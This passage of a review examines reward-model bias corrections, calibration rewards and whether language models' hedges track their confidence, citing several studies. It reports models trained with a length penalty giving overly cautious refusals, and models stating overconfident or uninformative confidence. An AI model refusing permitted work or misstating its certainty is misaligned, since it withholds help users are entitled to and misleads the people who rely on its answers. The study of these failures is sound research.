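Lamparth and colleagues infer the reason for the change. They suggest that models often hedge and elaborate when they are unsure, so a length penalty discourages hedging, and the reward model already favours confident answers. This is plausible, since "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, and an answer that includes it loses 0.72 points to the length penalty when $\lambda$ is 8, in addition to anything the reward model deducts. But they measured stated probabilities, not hedging phrases, and did not test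 whether the policy hedged less. Nor does this explain why accuracy fell.

Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and others in which the same kind of length penalty, used with different models, led to overly cautious refusals. So developers can't assume that shorter answers will always be more confident.

### What a benchmark of fixed responses leaves out

Lamparth and colleagues proved that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't show how a policy will change when it trains on the corrected scores. The change depends partly on which features occur together in the policy's own responses.

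A simple version of the mathematical setting in their proof shows how. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features such as length and confidence, and that these features follow a normal distribution in the starting policy's responses. If a correction removes a weight of $w$ on length, the optimal policy's average confidence changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{w \, \mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})}{\beta}$$

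Measure both features in standard deviations, so that the covariance is simply the correlation, and let $w$ and $\beta$ both be 0.5. The same correction then has three different effects:

| Correlation of length and confidence in the starting policy | Change in confidence after the correction |
|---|---|
| −0.4 (longer answers are less confident) | +0.4 |
| 0 | 0 |
| +0.4 (longer answers are more confident) | −0.4 |

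The benchmark results would be identical in all three cases, because only the starting policy differs. The reward model's preference for confidence does not appear in the formula. In this simple model, confidence changes only because it is correlated with length in the policy's responses.

A developer can see how correcting the scores changes a policy by training one policy on the original scores and another on the corrected ones, then comparing their responses. Best-of-N selection, which generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, is an alternative that takes less compute. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the change in true quality and the change in irrelevant features is enough to classify the main outcomes.

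| | Other features unchanged | Another feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality improved | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Quality fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They recommend testing at least two starting policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. Even then, the test covers only the features the developer measures, so a developer who removes a penalty for hedging, for example, may want to measure vagueness too.

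Of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, though two of those results came from new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Twelve others showed that a trained or selected policy improved but did not measure enough other features to rule out side effects. The remaining 13 did not measure how the policy's quality changed. These gaps in the evidence do not mean that the corrections failed, and some may have worked well.

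One of the new tests shows that a benchmark can mislead. Across a set of general instructions, a published correction for length reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, which are what best-of-N selection compares, three of the five reward models had a stronger correlation than before, now favouring shorter answers. The quality of the selected responses fell for two of the five models and rose for two. Direction removal, the method that Fein and colleagues applied to hedging, improved quality for four of the five when applied to length.

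### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers do ask their models to admit doubt. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) includes expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of errors. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In an earlier version, "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the list of rules given in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. "Do not lie" and the rule to avoid factual errors were one level higher.

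Such rules describe what a developer wants, but the training reward may favour something else. When a program can check the answers, the simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives a policy no reason to admit doubt, because a guess can only help. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score to the reward. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

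$$r = z - (s - z)^2$$

A policy with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.43 if it states 95%. The reward therefore favors honest confidence, unlike the bet-like reward of Leng and colleagues. It also favors accuracy, because a right answer earns at least 0 and a wrong one at most 0, so the policy can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it.

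In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse and the new reward improved it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small models and likewise found that they were most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness.

A model can be well calibrated on average even if its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and states 90% confidence on all of them. If training teaches it to state 70% every time, its calibration is perfect, but readers still can't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

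*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Before training, the models stated one of a few high confidence values for nearly all answers, right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. A calibration reward reduced the average error, but mostly by moving the models from some of these common values to others. Low values were so rare that the models had few chances to learn when they would earn a higher reward.

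These methods also need questions with known answers and confidence stated as a number. They do not directly teach a policy when to write "probably" in feedback on an essay, where no program can check the claim.

### Whether current models' hedges track their confidence

A model could use hedges differently from people and still be informative, as long as it used each one consistently. Liu and Cohan tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told each model to use at most one marker per sentence when it was uncertain.

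To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had the model answer the same question several more times and checked how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, the confidence was 0.8. They then averaged the confidence of all the sentences in each dataset that contained a given marker, such as "I think".

These averages were a fairly good guide to new questions from the same dataset, but a worse guide to questions from other datasets. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets, so a reader who learned what its "probably" meant on one kind of question could badly misread it on another.

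The models were better at distinguishing hedged sentences from unhedged ones than at distinguishing one hedge from another. For Qwen3-32B, the ranking of markers by confidence had an average correlation of 0.88 between datasets when it included unhedged sentences, but 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A hedge from these models shows that they are less sure, but the choice between "perhaps" and "probably" adds little reliable information.

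Liu and Cohan measured consistency, not correctness, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. They also did not compare models before and after preference training, so their results can't show whether that training made the hedges less reliable.

The newest models' stated confidence may be no better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so stated confidence mostly reflected which model had answered. This was one narrow and unusual task, and the models may do better on factual questions.

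Unreliable markers can also affect how people treat later answers. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people played 50 rounds of a trivia game, deciding each time whether to rely on an AI's answer. For one group, the AI stated five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, and for another, it hedged five right answers. Its other markers matched whether the answer was right.

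In the early rounds, the group that saw needless hedges made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the group that saw overconfident answers. In the later rounds, when the AI's markers were always accurate, the group that had seen needless hedges rose to 98%, while the other group rose only to 86%. With about 25 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that people recover more easily from an AI that hedges too much than from one that is too confident.
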